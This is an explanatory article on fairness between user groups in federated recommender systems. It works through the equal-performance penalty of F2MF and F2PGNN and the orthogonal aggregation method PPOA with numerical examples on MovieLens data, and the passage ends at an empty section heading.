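# Group fairness in federated recommender systems: equal performance across user groups and what it costs

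## Federated recommenders and the gap between user groups

A recommender system predicts which films, songs, products or jobs a person will like, mostly from the past choices of many people, and shows that person a short ranked list. Companies usually gather everyone's history on their servers and train a single model there. A federated recommender keeps each person's history on their phone or laptop, which trains the model on it and sends only the resulting changes to a central server. The server combines these changes into a shared model. In 2019 Ammad-ud-din, Ivannikova and colleagues presented the first federated form of collaborative filtering, which infers one person's tastes from the recorded choices of others, in *Federated Collaborative Filtering for Privacy-Preserving Personalized Recommendation System*. They were responding to European data protection law, which requires companies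 to ask for users' consent before collecting their data. Many users never consent, so the model has less data to train on.

Recommenders that keep users' histories on their devices can still serve some groups better than others. *The demographics of cool* reports that, in centralised systems, several standard algorithms are more accurate for the dominant demographic groups, which raises the overall average without helping other users. Liu, Ge and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness-aware Federated Matrix Factorization*, give the example of a job recommender that is much more accurate for one gender than for the other. Such a difference is harder to correct in a federated system because the server does not know which group each user belongs to.

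### Matrix factorisation

Most work on the problem starts from matrix factorisation, which Zhang, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Personalized Recommendation Models in Federated Settings*, call the most prevalent architecture in federated recommendation. Picture a table with a row for every user, a column for every film, and a rating wherever a user has rated a film. Nearly all of the cells are empty. Matrix factorisation fills them in by giving each user $u$ and each item $i$ a short list of numbers, called an embedding. The predicted rating is the dot product of the two lists:

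$$\hat r_{ui} = p_u \cdot q_i = p_{u1}q_{i1} + p_{u2}q_{i2} + \dots + p_{ud}q_{id}$$

Here $p_u$ is the user embedding, $q_i$ the item embedding and $d$ their length, which is typically a few dozen. Training starts from arbitrary numbers and adjusts them until the squared errors on the known ratings are small. Chai, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Secure Federated Matrix Factorization*, give the standard procedure. For one known rating $r_{ui}$, with error $e = r_{ui} - \hat r_{ui}$ and step size $\gamma$, and leaving out a small term that keeps the embeddings from growing too large, the two updates are:

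$$p_u \leftarrow p_u + 2\gamma e\, q_i \qquad\qquad q_i \leftarrow q_i + 2\gamma e\, p_u$$

Suppose the user's embedding is (1, 2) and the film's embedding is (1.5, 1). The prediction is 1 × 1.5 + 2 × 1 = 3.5 stars. The user gave the film 5 stars, so the error is 1.5. With a step size of 0.05, the multiplier $2\gamma e$ is 0.15. The user's embedding moves to (1.225, 2.15), the film's embedding moves to (1.65, 1.30), and the new prediction is 4.82.

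Many systems ignore how many stars a user gave an item and predict only whether the user will choose it. Ammad-ud-din and colleagues turned every rating, high or low, into a 1 and every blank into a 0. A blank may mean that the user dislikes the film or has never heard of it, so their training loss gives more weight to the 1s than to the 0s.

### One round of federated training

The two updates have different needs. The user embedding changes only in response to that user's own ratings, so a device can compute the change alone. An item embedding must respond to everyone who rated the item, but each person's contribution is a separate term in a sum, and each device can compute its own term. Federated training exploits this split. Mi, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *A Scenario-Oriented Survey of Federated Recommender Systems*, set out the general loop:

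1. The server picks a sample of clients and sends them the current item embeddings. (A client is one user's device taking part in training. In some other federated systems a client is a whole company or platform.)
2. Each device puts the item embeddings together with its user embedding, which it created itself when it joined, and takes one or more training steps on the user's own history.
3. The device uploads its changes to the item embeddings. It keeps the history and the new user embedding.
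4. The server averages the uploads, a step known as aggregation, and applies the result to the shared item embeddings. The next round begins.

If the model also uses a neural network to score user-item pairs, the devices normally share that network the same way they share the item embeddings.

In the example above, the device would upload the change (+0.15, +0.30) for the film. If one other device took part and its user liked the film less, it might upload (−0.05, −0.10). The server would average the two changes and move the film's embedding by (+0.05, +0.10), to (1.55, 1.10). The first user's predicted rating after the round would then be 4.26 instead of 4.82. The shared item embeddings are a compromise among all the contributors, and only the user embedding is fitted to one person.

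Designers can choose how the server weights each user's upload. In the common formula that Mi and colleagues give, each upload counts in proportion to the size of the user's history, so a user with 200 ratings has ten times the influence of a user with 20. Liu and colleagues weight all users equally.

Federated training may reduce overall accuracy only slightly. Ammad-ud-din and colleagues found their federated model statistically similar to the centralised one, both on film ratings and on data from an in-house service. But federation doesn't fully protect privacy. Chai and colleagues proved that a server that sees one user's unprotected uploads from two successive rounds can work out that user's ratings, and they proposed encrypting the uploads so that the server can add them up without reading them. With or without encryption, the server doesn't receive users' gender or age during training.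 Each device can measure how good its own recommendations are, but not how good other users' recommendations are.

### Scoring a list of ten

To test a recommender, researchers hide part of each user's history, train on the rest, and compare the predictions with what they hid. Three measures recur in the experiments on group gaps. Suppose the researchers hid one film that a user had watched, and the system ranks it third in a list of ten.

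**HR@10**, the hit ratio, is 1 if the hidden film is among the ten and 0 otherwise. This user scores 1, and would also score 1 if the film were in tenth place. Averaged over many users, HR@10 is the share whose hidden film is on the list.

**NDCG@10**, short for normalised discounted cumulative gain, also gives more credit for higher positions. A hidden film in place $k$ gets a credit of $1/\log_2(k+1)$, which is 1 in first place, 0.5 in third, 0.33 in seventh and 0.29 in tenth. A film outside the list gets 0. This user scores 0.5. If the researchers hid several films, they add up the credits and divide by the highest possible total. With two hidden films in third and seventh place, the credits add up to 0.83. The highest possible total, with the films in first and second place, is 1.63, so the score is 0.51.

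**RMSE**, the root mean squared error, measures the error in predicted star ratings, and lower is better. Suppose the researchers hid the user's ratings of all ten films, and the predictions miss by half a star on six, one star on three and two stars on one. The squared errors add up to 6 × 0.25 + 3 × 1 + 4 = 8.5. Their mean is 0.85, and its square root gives an RMSE of 0.92. The two-star miss accounts for nearly half of the total because squaring gives large errors more weight.

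In the tables Zhang and colleagues compiled, systems that predict choices are mostly evaluated with HR, NDCG or similar ranking measures, and systems that predict star ratings mostly with RMSE. Group gaps can't be converted between the two kinds of measure. Test procedures also differ. Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Privacy-Preserving Orthogonal Aggregation for Guaranteeing Gender Fairness in Federated Recommendation*, held out one interaction per user, whereas Liu and colleagues held out the most recent tenth of each user's history for the final test.

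### The group gap

Let $F(u)$ be the quality of user $u$'s recommendations on one of these measures, and let $G_0$ and $G_1$ be two groups with no members in common. The group gap is the absolute difference between the two group averages:

$$\text{gap} = \left|\; \frac{1}{|G_0|}\sum_{u \in G_0} F(u) \;-\; \frac{1}{|G_1|}\sum_{u \in G_1} F(u) \;\right|$$

Liu and colleagues use this definition, and most later work follows them. For three or more groups, such as age bands, they compare each group with everyone outside it and average the differences. Each person counts once within a group, no matter how many films they have rated.

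Averaging over all users can hide differences between groups. For example, a service might have 4,331 men with an average NDCG@10 of 0.40 and 1,709 women with an average of 0.30. The average over all users is 0.372. A change that raises the men's score to 0.42 but leaves the women's at 0.30 lifts the overall score to 0.386, which looks like progress. Ding and colleagues therefore report overall quality as the average of the two group scores, which gives women and men equal weight.

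The absolute value of the gap doesn't show which group has the higher measured quality, and this is often not the group with more users. Ding and colleagues trained plain federated matrix factorisation, with no adjustment for fairness, on two collections of film ratings. On the larger one, men were the majority and got better recommendations, with a gap in NDCG@10 of 0.0234. On the smaller one, women were the minority but did very slightly better than men, with an NDCG@10 of 0.2072 against 0.2061.

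Differences that small could be due to chance, because the smaller collection has only 273 women. One more woman whose hidden film makes the list raises the women's HR@10 by 0.0037, so the HR@10 gap of 0.0128 that Ding and colleagues measured there amounts to a different result for three or four women. On the larger collection the gap was 0.0429, equivalent to about 73 of 1,709 women, which is much harder to attribute to chance.

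Researchers form the groups in two ways. Some use a personal attribute, usually gender and sometimes age, which users must disclose and may prefer to keep private. Others use activity. Liu and colleagues call the 20% of users with the most interactions "active" and everyone else "inactive". *Offline Evaluation Measures of Fairness in Recommender Systems* (2026) describes group fairness as similar usefulness for different groups of users, whatever their background or level of activity, so it covers both kinds of group. Activity is counted and can change from month to month, and Liu and colleagues suggest that a service may treat it as shareable while keeping gender private. Unlike the usual minority, the active 20% are the users about whom the system has the most data.

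### The MovieLens data

Nearly all the experiments use two datasets from MovieLens, a film recommendation site run by the GroupLens research group at the University of Minnesota. The counts by gender below come from *Feedback Loop and Bias Amplification in Recommender Systems* (2020) for the larger dataset and *Aggregating User Preferences while Ensuring Equity, Diversity, and Inclusion using Graph Summarization* (2026) for the smaller.

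| | MovieLens-100K | MovieLens-1M |
|---|---|---|
| Period | Ratings from September 1997 to April 1998 | Users who joined in 2000 |
| Users | 943 | 6,040 |
| Men | 670 (71%) | 4,331 (72%) |
| Women | 273 (29%) | 1,709 (28%) |
| Films | 1,682 | 3,706 |
| Ratings | 100,000 | 1,000,209 |

In MovieLens-1M, men gave 753,769 ratings and women gave 246,440, or about 174 per man and 144 per woman. Women are 28% of the users and contribute 25% of the ratings.

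The MovieLens data are convenient but unusual. Every user in both collections has rated at least 20 films, so people who try a service a few times and leave are missing, and even the "inactive" group in an activity split consists of fairly committed raters. Users stated their own gender and age, and nobody checked their answers, according to the notes in IEEE DataPort's *MovieLens 1m*. The records allow only two genders. The ratings are also a quarter of a century old, and all of them concern films, where a poor recommendation does little harm. Liu and colleagues added Amazon film reviews, for activity groups only, and Ding and colleagues added check-ins by 899 New York users of the location app Foursquare. MovieLens is still the dataset most studies share. Zhang and colleagues list fifteen federated matrix factorisation systems, all with results on some version of it.

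### Federated recommendation in 2025 and 2026

Mi and colleagues counted publications on federated recommendation from 2019 to early 2025 and found that the number was growing, but that most studies used basic collaborative filtering and few dealt with more practical settings. Live tests are rare and small. In *Beyond Centralization*, Slokom and Bellogin (2026) ran a federated film recommender with 22 participants in six countries for 53 days early in 2026, and they describe it as among the first live deployments followed over time. Participants rated their satisfaction at 3.93 out of 5 on average. Twenty-two people are far too few to compare groups, so what researchers know about group gaps comes from simulations on stored ratings.

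A newer line of work changes what the devices share. In *Federated Recommender Agents*, Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026) put a language model with fixed parameters on each device. The device writes short, plain-language notes about how people in a given situation tend to choose, without naming the items or the user's particular tastes, and the server merges the notes into a common store. In tests across three domains, the system made better recommendations than the federated and language-model systems they compared it with. Because it has no item embeddings to average, methods that narrow a gap between user groups by adjusting numerical updates don't apply to it.

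Researchers disagree about how to handle a gap between user groups in systems that average numerical updates. Liu and colleagues add a penalty to the training loss that grows with the gap, which pushes the groups towards equal quality. Ding and colleagues object that this holds back the better-served group, and want each group's recommendations to improve without making the other's worse. Others reject equality between groups as the target and prefer alternatives such as similar accuracy for every individual user or rewards in proportion to each participant's contribution.

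## The case for penalising unequal performance

In 2022 Liu and colleagues presented fairness-aware federated matrix factorisation (F2MF), the first federated recommender designed to serve user groups equally well. Agrawal, Sirohi and colleagues (2024) applied its method to a more complex model, F2PGNN, in *No Prejudice! Fair Federated Graph Neural Networks for Personalized Recommendation*. Both teams hold that a service should not work worse for people because of their group. For example, a job recommender that is more accurate for men shows women fewer openings that suit them. Agrawal and colleagues also cite healthcare and finance as services where this matters.

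*Towards Fairness in Provably Communication-Efficient Federated Recommender Systems* (2024) cites evidence that Google's advertising showed better jobs to men than to women. That is a gap in which jobs people saw, not in accuracy, but either can keep women out of good jobs. Liu and colleagues also point out that people often hide their gender or age because they fear unfair treatment, so a service can't rely on users disclosing it to get the problem fixed.

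Agrawal and colleagues write the aim as an equation in which the expected quality of a user's recommendations is the same in both groups. Training will rarely reach exact equality, so both teams measure the gap and train the model to shrink it. They also argue that this adds little overhead, because each device needs only a few extra numbers and one extra multiplication.

### A price on the gap

Liu and colleagues classify methods for making a recommender fairer by when they are applied. Engineers can rebalance the data before training, change the training objective, or reorder the recommended lists afterwards. F2MF changes the training objective, as centralised systems had done before it. In 2017, for example, Kamishima and Akaho penalised the squared difference between two groups' average predicted scores, and *Bridging Jensen Gap for Max-Min Group Fairness Optimization in Recommendation*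 (2025) still uses their method as a baseline.

F2MF penalises the difference in recommendation quality. With $A$ as the average quality for group $G_0$ and $B$ as the average for group $G_1$, the model minimises:

$$L = L_{\text{rec}} + \lambda\,|A-B|^{\rho}$$

$L_{\text{rec}}$ is the ordinary recommendation loss, which falls as predictions improve. The fairness weight $\lambda$ sets how heavily the gap is penalised, and the exponent $\rho$ is 1 or 2.

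Suppose $\rho$ is 1 and the recommendation loss is an average over the 4,331 men and 1,709 women of MovieLens-1M. One model has an average loss of 0.50 for men and 0.60 for women, so its overall loss is 0.528 and its gap is 0.10. A second model has losses of 0.54 and 0.56, which gives a higher overall loss of 0.546 but a gap of 0.02. Without a penalty, training favours the first model. With $\lambda$ = 0.5, the totals are 0.578 and 0.556, and training favours the second. Compared with the first model, the second has an average loss 0.04 lower for women and 0.04 higher for men, although there are about two and a half times as many men.

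### Why the training loss stands in for ranking quality

In this example $A$ and $B$ came from the training loss, although users care about the list they see. Liu and colleagues would have liked to use a ranking measure such as NDCG@10, but a model that learns in small steps can't train on one directly. Suppose a user's hidden film is third in the list with a predicted score of 3.5, behind a film with 3.7. Raising the hidden film's score to 3.6 leaves the list unchanged, but raising it to 3.71 moves the film into second place, and NDCG@10 jumps from 0.50 to 0.63. Training follows the slope of the measure, which is zero everywhere except at the jump, where it doesn't exist. Smooth approximations exist, but Liu and colleagues doubted that improving any one of them would also improve all the other ranking measures.

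They therefore set each user's quality to the negative of that user's own training loss:

$$F(u) = -L_u$$

The device already computes this loss, and it is smooth. In F2MF, the loss is computed on pairs of items, one the user chose and one picked at random from the rest, and it falls as the chosen item's score rises above the other's. In F2PGNN, it is the average squared error on the user's ratings. Both methods compute the loss on the history the device trains on, so $A$ and $B$ measure how well the model fits each group's past choices.

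A smaller gap in training loss between groups does not always mean a smaller gap in recommendation quality. Liu and colleagues measured both on MovieLens-1M, using recall, the share of a user's hidden items that make the list, and F1, which combines recall with precision, the share of the list that consists of hidden items. When they grouped users by gender, the gap narrowed on every measure as $\lambda$ rose, until training became unstable. When they grouped users by activity, the gap narrowed for lists of one and for recall in lists of ten, but widened on other measures. Equalising the training loss was therefore an unreliable way to equalise recommendation quality between activity groups.

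### From the penalty to one multiplication

With the substitution in place, the penalty becomes very simple. Take $\rho$ = 1 and suppose the men are better served, so that $|A-B|$ is just $A-B$. Since $A$ is minus the men's average loss and $B$ is minus the women's, the total is:

$$L = L_{\text{rec}} + \lambda\,(\text{women's average loss} - \text{men's average loss})$$

The penalty adds an extra helping of the women's loss and takes away some of the men's. Each user's own loss therefore still appears in the total, only with a different weight. A device can apply that weight to its gradient, the list of slopes that determines how far each number in the model should move. In Liu and colleagues' formula, user $u$'s gradient becomes:

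$$D\cdot\nabla L_u, \qquad D = 1-\lambda\,C\,|A-B|^{\rho-1}$$

$C$ equals $\rho$ for a user in the better-served group and $-\rho$ for a user in the worse-served group. The factor $D$ scales the gradient. When $\rho$ = 1, the term $|A-B|^{0}$ equals 1, so at $\lambda$ = 0.5, $D$ is 0.5 for every user in the better-served group and 1.5 for every user in the worse-served group, whether the gap is 0.10 or 0.0001.

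According to Liu and colleagues, the group with low performance has to learn faster and the group with high performance slower. This fully describes the effect on a user embedding. Only that user's loss depends on it, so halving the gradient halves the step without changing its direction. Many users' losses depend on each item embedding, so there $D$ also changes whose errors count for more.

In the first section's example, two users uploaded the changes (+0.15, +0.30) and (−0.05, −0.10) for a film, and a plain average moved the film's embedding by (+0.05, +0.10). If the first user belongs to the better-served group, $D$ shrinks the first upload to (+0.075, +0.15) and enlarges the second to (−0.075, −0.15), so they cancel and the film's embedding doesn't move. The first user's embedding also moves only half as far. After the round, the model predicts that this user will give the film 3.74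 stars instead of 4.26, although the true rating is 5.

Across all of MovieLens-1M, men account for 72% of the total weight in plain training if the server weights every device equally. Scaling men's uploads by 0.5 and women's by 1.5 gives the 1,709 women 54% of the total. The scaled weights add up to 4,729, but the server still divides by all 6,040 users, so if the uploads are otherwise alike, the shared model takes steps about a fifth shorter than before.

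### Running it on devices

The penalty looks badly suited to federated training, in which each device works only on its own user's part of the loss. The gap between groups depends on every user's recommendation quality and group, and training would be impractical if each device had to wait for all the others before each step.

The gradient scale removes most of this difficulty, because a device needs only $A$, $B$ and its own user's group to calculate $D$. F2MF adds three things to the usual round:

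1. The server sends out the two group averages along with the item embeddings.
2. Each device works out its own $D$ and multiplies its gradient by it before updating.
3. Each device uploads four more numbers, a quality score and a count for each group. A man whose loss is 0.5 would send −0.5 and 1 for the men, and 0 and 0 for the women. The device adds random noise to these numbers to hide which group its user is in.

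The server divides the summed scores by the summed counts to get new averages. Liu and colleagues drop the rarely rated films from MovieLens-1M, which leaves 3,043. With 64 numbers per film, a device would upload 194,752 numbers in each round, and the penalty adds four more.

The averages a device receives are one round old, since the server can compute new ones only after the devices have reported. Liu and colleagues accept this delay because averages change little between rounds once training has settled, and they found that the old ones still controlled the gap. There are no averages at the start, so both systems set $A$ and $B$ to 1. The published formula treats a tie as a lead for $G_0$, so in the first round it slows down whichever group the engineers happened to number 0. One round of this is harmless, but the same all-or-nothing switch causes problems later.

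### Why the scale flips back and forth

With $\rho$ = 1, the penalty is equally strong however small the gap is. This works as intended while one group is clearly ahead. Near equality, the penalty moves the worse-served group past the other, the scales swap, and the next update pushes in the opposite direction.

The delay makes the swings wider because the devices keep slowing the leading group for a round after the other group has overtaken it. Suppose the men lead by 0.04, and each round moves the lead by 0.03 in favour of whichever group has the larger scale. With up-to-date averages, the men's lead would run 0.04, 0.01, −0.02, 0.01, −0.02 and so on, staying within 0.02 of equality after the first round. With averages one round old, it would run 0.04, 0.01, −0.02, −0.05, −0.02, 0.01, 0.04 and then repeat.

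Each swap in which group is ahead also changes how far the shared model moves. On MovieLens-1M the average scale is 0.78 while men are ahead and 1.22 while women are, so the typical step grows by more than half when the lead passes from men to women.

Liu and colleagues saw this in training when they varied $\lambda$ from −0.7 to 0.9. They included negative values, which reward inequality, to see whether the trend continued below zero. Raising $\lambda$ narrowed the gap steadily up to a threshold. Above it, the estimated gap fell almost to zero, $D$ swapped frequently, the training curves became unstable and accuracy changed sharply. The threshold differed between datasets and groupings, so a service would have to find its own by trial.

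Setting $\rho$ to 2 avoids the jolt because the correction weakens as the gap closes. At $\lambda$ = 0.5 and a gap of 0.02, the scales are 0.98 and 1.02. Liu and colleagues rejected this version because such small corrections hardly affect training. Raising $\lambda$ enough to matter at the end of training makes the corrections far too large at the beginning, when the gap is wider. At $\lambda$ = 10, the scales are a useful 0.6 and 1.4 when the gap is 0.02, but −1 and 3 when it is 0.10.

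Flips are more frequent with more groups. For three or more, Liu and colleagues average each group's scale over its comparisons with the other groups. If each comparison keeps its sign, five age bands at $\lambda$ = 0.5 get scales of 0.5, 0.75, 1, 1.25 and 1.5, from the best served to the worst. Any two adjacent bands can swap places. In their centralised version of the method, they found that swaps were even more frequent and chaotic across age bands than between two groups. They suggest that some age bands stay close to the average even when the overall differences are large, so their sign keeps changing.

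### The missing group size

The published scale is not quite the gradient of the published penalty. $A$ and $B$ are averages, so each man's loss enters the penalty divided by 4,331 and each woman's divided by 1,709. Both teams' derivations drop this division. Restoring it when the recommendation loss is an average over all $N$ users, as Agrawal and colleagues define it, gives:

$$D = 1-\lambda\,C\,|A-B|^{\rho-1}\,\frac{N}{|G|}$$

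Here $|G|$ is the size of the user's group. On MovieLens-1M, $N/|G|$ is 1.39 for men and 3.53 for women. The table shows both versions for the values of $\lambda$ that Agrawal and colleagues tested, with $\rho$ = 1 and men as the better-served group.

| $\lambda$ | Published $D$, men | Published $D$, women | Exact $D$, men | Exact $D$, women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 1.3 | 0.58 | 2.06 |
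| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.30 | 2.77 |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 1.7 | 0.02 | 3.47 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.9 | −0.26 | 4.18 |

The omission changes the balance between the two groups because they differ in size, at 72% and 28%. With equal groups, it would only halve the effective $\lambda$. At $\lambda$ = 0.5, the exact scales give women 78% of the total weight, compared with 54% under the published scales. The exact scales also average 1, so the shared model's steps no longer shrink or grow with each swap.

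Agrawal and colleagues restrict $\lambda$, which they write as $\beta$, to $0 \le \lambda < 1$. This keeps the published scale above zero, but the exact scale for the better-served group turns negative when $\lambda$ exceeds that group's share of all users, which is about 0.72 for the men of MovieLens-1M. A device with a negative scale trains in reverse and makes its own user's predictions worse.

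This is a property of the penalty itself, as comparing two finished models shows. The earlier model has losses of 0.50 for men and 0.60 for women. A second model has losses of 0.59 and 0.60, so it is worse for men on average and no better for women. At $\lambda$ = 0.5 the first model has the lower total, 0.578 against 0.598. At $\lambda$ = 0.9 the second does, 0.602 against 0.618, so the penalty favours a model that benefits neither group. This is levelling down, which means closing a gap by making the better-served group worse off without a matching gain for the other.

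A small better-served group reaches that point at a much lower $\lambda$. Women are 29% of the users in MovieLens-100K, so if a model served them better than men, the limit on $\lambda$ would be 0.29. If the most active fifth of users are better served, the limit is 0.2, and at $\lambda$ = 0.5 their exact scale is −1.5.

Liu and colleagues define the recommendation loss as a sum over users instead of an average. Under that definition, the exact scales at $\lambda$ = 0.5 would be 0.9999 for men and 1.0003 for women, so the penalty would have practically no effect. Their experiments and those of Agrawal and colleagues used the published scale, which is gentler than the exact one for an averaged loss and vastly stronger than the exact one for a summed loss. The results are evidence about a workable rule for reweighting users, but provide little evidence about the penalty as defined. In these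 experiments, a $\lambda$ of 0.5 does not give the gap the weight that the formula suggests.

### F2PGNN: the same scale on a graph

The method does not depend on matrix factorisation, because $D$ multiplies whatever gradient a device computes. Agrawal and colleagues therefore replaced F2MF's model with a graph neural network, which treats users and films as points, connects each user to every film they have rated, and computes each point's embedding using those of its neighbours.

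Each device has data only on the films its own user rated, so its graph is a small star. F2PGNN first enlarges this graph. Each device encrypts the identifiers of its films and uploads them with its user embedding. The server can't read the identifiers, but it can detect when two match, and it sends each device the anonymous embeddings of other people who rated the same films. In later rounds, a device has to encrypt only newly rated films. This departs from the usual practice of keeping user embeddings on the device.

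The device then runs a graph attention network, which replaces each embedding with a weighted average of its neighbours' embeddings and transforms the result. The network learns both the weights and the transformation. If a film has two neighbours with the embeddings (1, 2) and (3, 0), and the weights are 0.75 and 0.25, the average is (1.5, 1.5). The embedding of a person with few ratings can use information from people with similar histories, through the films they share. Finally, the device predicts the ratings, computes its loss, multiplies the gradient by $D$ and sends its update with the four group numbers, much as in F2MF.

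An added privacy step can interfere with the penalty. After multiplying its gradient by $D$, each device caps the gradient's length before adding noise. Suppose the cap is 0.4 and two users, one from each group, both have gradients of length 0.4. Multiplying by $D$ shrinks the better-served user's gradient to 0.2 and grows the other's to 0.6, which the cap then cuts back to 0.4. The penalty still slows learning from the better-served user but no longer speeds up learning from the other, so the gap closes mainly by making performance worse for the better-served user. How often this happens depends on how many gradients are near the cap.

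Agrawal and colleagues report that F2PGNN cuts group unfairness by 47% to 99% compared with F2MF. Most of this reduction does not come from the penalty. The table shows the gap between the groups' prediction errors in their tests, with the penalty off and at its highest setting.

| Data and grouping | F2MF, $\lambda$ = 0 | F2MF, $\lambda$ = 0.9 | F2PGNN, $\lambda$ = 0 | F2PGNN, $\lambda$ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
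| MovieLens-100K, gender | 0.124 | 0.121 | 0.054 | 0.049 |
| MovieLens-100K, activity | 0.245 | 0.229 | 0.081 | 0.080 |
| MovieLens-1M, gender | 0.244 | 0.240 | 0.042 | 0.037 |
| MovieLens-1M, activity | 0.880 | 0.791 | 0.072 | 0.038 |
| Amazon films, activity | 2.544 | 2.516 | 0.016 | 0.005 |

F2PGNN's reported improvement over F2MF on the gender gap in MovieLens-1M is 84%, but its gap is already 83% smaller with the penalty off in both systems. Agrawal and colleagues acknowledge this smaller starting gap and credit the richer information in the graph. Within F2PGNN, raising $\lambda$ from 0 to 0.9 narrowed the gender gap by 9% and 13% on the two MovieLens datasets. It narrowed the activity gap by 48% on MovieLens-1M, 67% on Amazon and only 1% on MovieLens-100K.

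Between the two settings in the F2MF columns, the gap changed unevenly. For activity on MovieLens-100K, it went from 0.245 to 0.178, 0.253, 0.158 and 0.229 as $\lambda$ rose from 0 to 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. Agrawal and colleagues, like Liu and colleagues before them, describe F2MF as unstable beyond a threshold. F2PGNN's gap changed smoothly in four of the five tests. So the penalty can be used to adjust the gap, at least in F2PGNN, but for gender it had far less effect than changing the model did. Neither version lost much overall accuracy in these tests, though overall accuracy doesn't measure the effect on the better-served group.

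In late 2024, Ding and colleagues wrote that systems developed after F2MF had continued to use its constraint. The best-known systems that use it are still F2MF and F2PGNN. In a 2025 survey of the field, Mi and colleagues name F2PGNN as the pioneer in reducing bias between groups of users and call for more general frameworks. Some newer work does not change the loss. *Fairness-aware federated recommender design* (2026) describes FFRec, which chooses the users who train in each round by the size of their histories, the likely effect of their privacy noise and how often they have already taken part. On MovieLens and Netflix data, it improved fairness by 10% to 39%.

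## The case for improving each group without holding another back

The equal-performance penalty narrows the gap between groups partly by slowing what the model learns from the better-served group. Ding and colleagues argue that this is unfair to that group and leaves the main cause of the gap in place, because the majority's tastes still dominate the average that everyone receives. Their method, privacy-preserving orthogonal aggregation (PPOA), gives men and women separate averages without revealing to the server which group each user belongs to.

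Ding and colleagues also start from a different idea of fairness than Liu and colleagues, who wanted equal quality across groups. They say that a model should not ignore a minority's preferences, and that the majority's data should not bias what the minority gets. A recommender could meet both conditions and still serve one group better than the other.

### What the Pareto principle rules out

According to Ding and colleagues, forcing equal performance can damage the better-served group's model, which contradicts the principle of Pareto optimisation. The philosopher Temkin gives the usual definition in *Equality, Priority, and the Levelling Down Objection*, that a situation is Pareto optimal if nobody could become better off without somebody else becoming worse off.

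The principle allows much of what the penalty does. In the earlier example, the plain model had average losses of 0.50 for men and 0.60 for women, and a penalty with $\lambda$ = 0.5 favoured a model with losses of 0.54 and 0.56. The second model is worse for men and better for women, so the principle doesn't rank either model above the other. The penalty would break the principle here only if engineers could have trained a model with, say, 0.50 for men and 0.56 for women. The penalty does break the principle in the levelling-down example, where $\lambda$ = 0.9 favoured losses of 0.59 for men and 0.60 for women.

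The penalty rewards worse predictions for the better-served group once $\lambda$ exceeds that group's share of all users. On MovieLens-1M, this doesn't happen at $\lambda$ = 0.5 while men get better predictions, but it would if women did. Engineers can rule this out for both groups only by keeping $\lambda$ below the smaller group's share, which is 0.28 here. Below that limit, the model with the lowest penalised loss is always Pareto optimal with respect to the two groups' average training losses, and the penalty only changes which Pareto-optimal model has the lowest penalised loss.

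When $\lambda$ is below 1, the gentler rule that Liu and colleagues ran never makes a device train against its own user. But it also slows changes to the better-served user's own embedding, which nobody else's predictions use. A man whose embedding moves half as far in each round gets worse recommendations until he catches up, which he never does if training stops early. This delay by itself doesn't help any woman. The complaint about holding people back is right in this case, and a service could address it by scaling only the uploads for the shared item embeddings.

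A Pareto-optimal trade can still be unfair to the group that loses by it. Ding and colleagues call the constraint unfair to the "superior group" and say this group often contributes more of the data. But they mainly argue that engineers don't have to make the trade, because it arises from forcing both groups to share one average.

### One average for two sets of tastes

Ding and colleagues list three things that can make a federated recommender unfair to women: lower measured performance, fewer women in the data, and different tastes. They say the penalty addresses only the first. In their view, the damage happens during aggregation, when the larger group's updates outweigh the smaller group's.

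If the men's uploads would move one number in a film's embedding by −0.05 on average and the women's would move it by +0.10, the plain average with 72% men and 28% women is −0.008. The number moves slightly down, although the women's average change is upward and twice as large.

The penalty takes some account of the imbalance in the data because it changes this average. At $\lambda$ = 0.5 it raises the women's share of the total weight from 28% to 54%, and the number in the example moves by +0.025 instead. This is a quarter of the change in the women's uploads, and it is in the wrong direction for the men. The new weights shift the compromise, but the film still has only one embedding for everyone.

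A shared film embedding doesn't force users to have the same tastes, however. Each user has a personal embedding, so the model can place a film close to the women who like it and far from the men who don't. Sharing does harm when the film embedding is too short to hold every distinction that matters to users. Ding and colleagues use 32 numbers per film. Training sets them to capture the distinctions that lower the total loss most. When most users are men, those tend to be distinctions that matter to men. How much women lose depends on how far their tastes differ from men's in the data.

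### How orthogonal aggregation works

If the server knew everyone's gender, it could simply average the men's and the women's uploads separately. It doesn't, so Ding and colleagues have each device encode its upload in a way that keeps the two groups apart even after the server has added everything together. A round goes as follows:

1. A trusted third party picks two small whole numbers, $p$ and $q$, and publishes an attribute vector for each group: $(p, q)$ for men and $(-q, p)$ for women. The dot product of the two vectors is $-pq + qp = 0$, which means that they are orthogonal, or at right angles.
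2. Each device multiplies every number in its upload by its own group's vector, which turns each number into a pair. It also sends the vector itself, which serves as a headcount.
3. Each device adds random masks that cancel in the sum, so the server can read the total but no single upload. The server adds up all the pairs and sends the totals to everyone.
4. Each device takes the dot product of every total with its own group's vector and divides by $p^2+q^2$. This recovers the total for its own group. Doing the same with the headcount gives the number of people in the group, and dividing one by the other gives the group's average.

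Suppose the men's vector is (1, 2) and the women's is (−2, 1). Two men upload 3 and 5, and one woman uploads 4.

| Device | Number to upload | Encoded number | Headcount |
|---|---|---|---|
| First man | 3 | (3, 6) | (1, 2) |
| Second man | 5 | (5, 10) | (1, 2) |
| Woman | 4 | (−8, 4) | (−2, 1) |
| Sum that the server sees | | (0, 20) | (0, 5) |

The men's devices compute 0 × 1 + 20 × 2 = 40 and divide by 1² + 2² = 5, which gives 8, the sum of 3 and 5. The woman's device computes 0 × (−2) + 20 × 1 = 20 and divides by 5, which gives her own 4. The same calculation on the headcount gives (0 × 1 + 5 × 2) / 5 = 2 men and (0 × (−2) + 5 × 1) / 5 = 1 woman. Each group's average happens to be 4.

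The total is 8 × (1, 2) + 4 × (−2, 1). Taking its dot product with (1, 2) gives 8 × 5 for the men's part and 4 × 0 for the woman's part, so her contribution disappears. The masks are essential because the second number in every man's encoded pair is twice the first, so an unmasked upload would reveal his gender.

The same scheme works for any number of groups. With $v$ groups, each attribute vector needs $v$ entries, and the vectors of groups $e$ and $f$ must satisfy:

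$$\mathbf{v}^e\cdot\mathbf{v}^f=\begin{cases}\mu & \text{if } e=f\\ 0 & \text{if } e\neq f\end{cases}$$

Here $\mu$ is a fixed positive number, 5 in the example. Ding and colleagues' theorem has the two cases swapped. That must be a misprint, because only the zero vector has a dot product of 0 with itself, and their proof uses the correct version.

### Two recommenders in one set of messages

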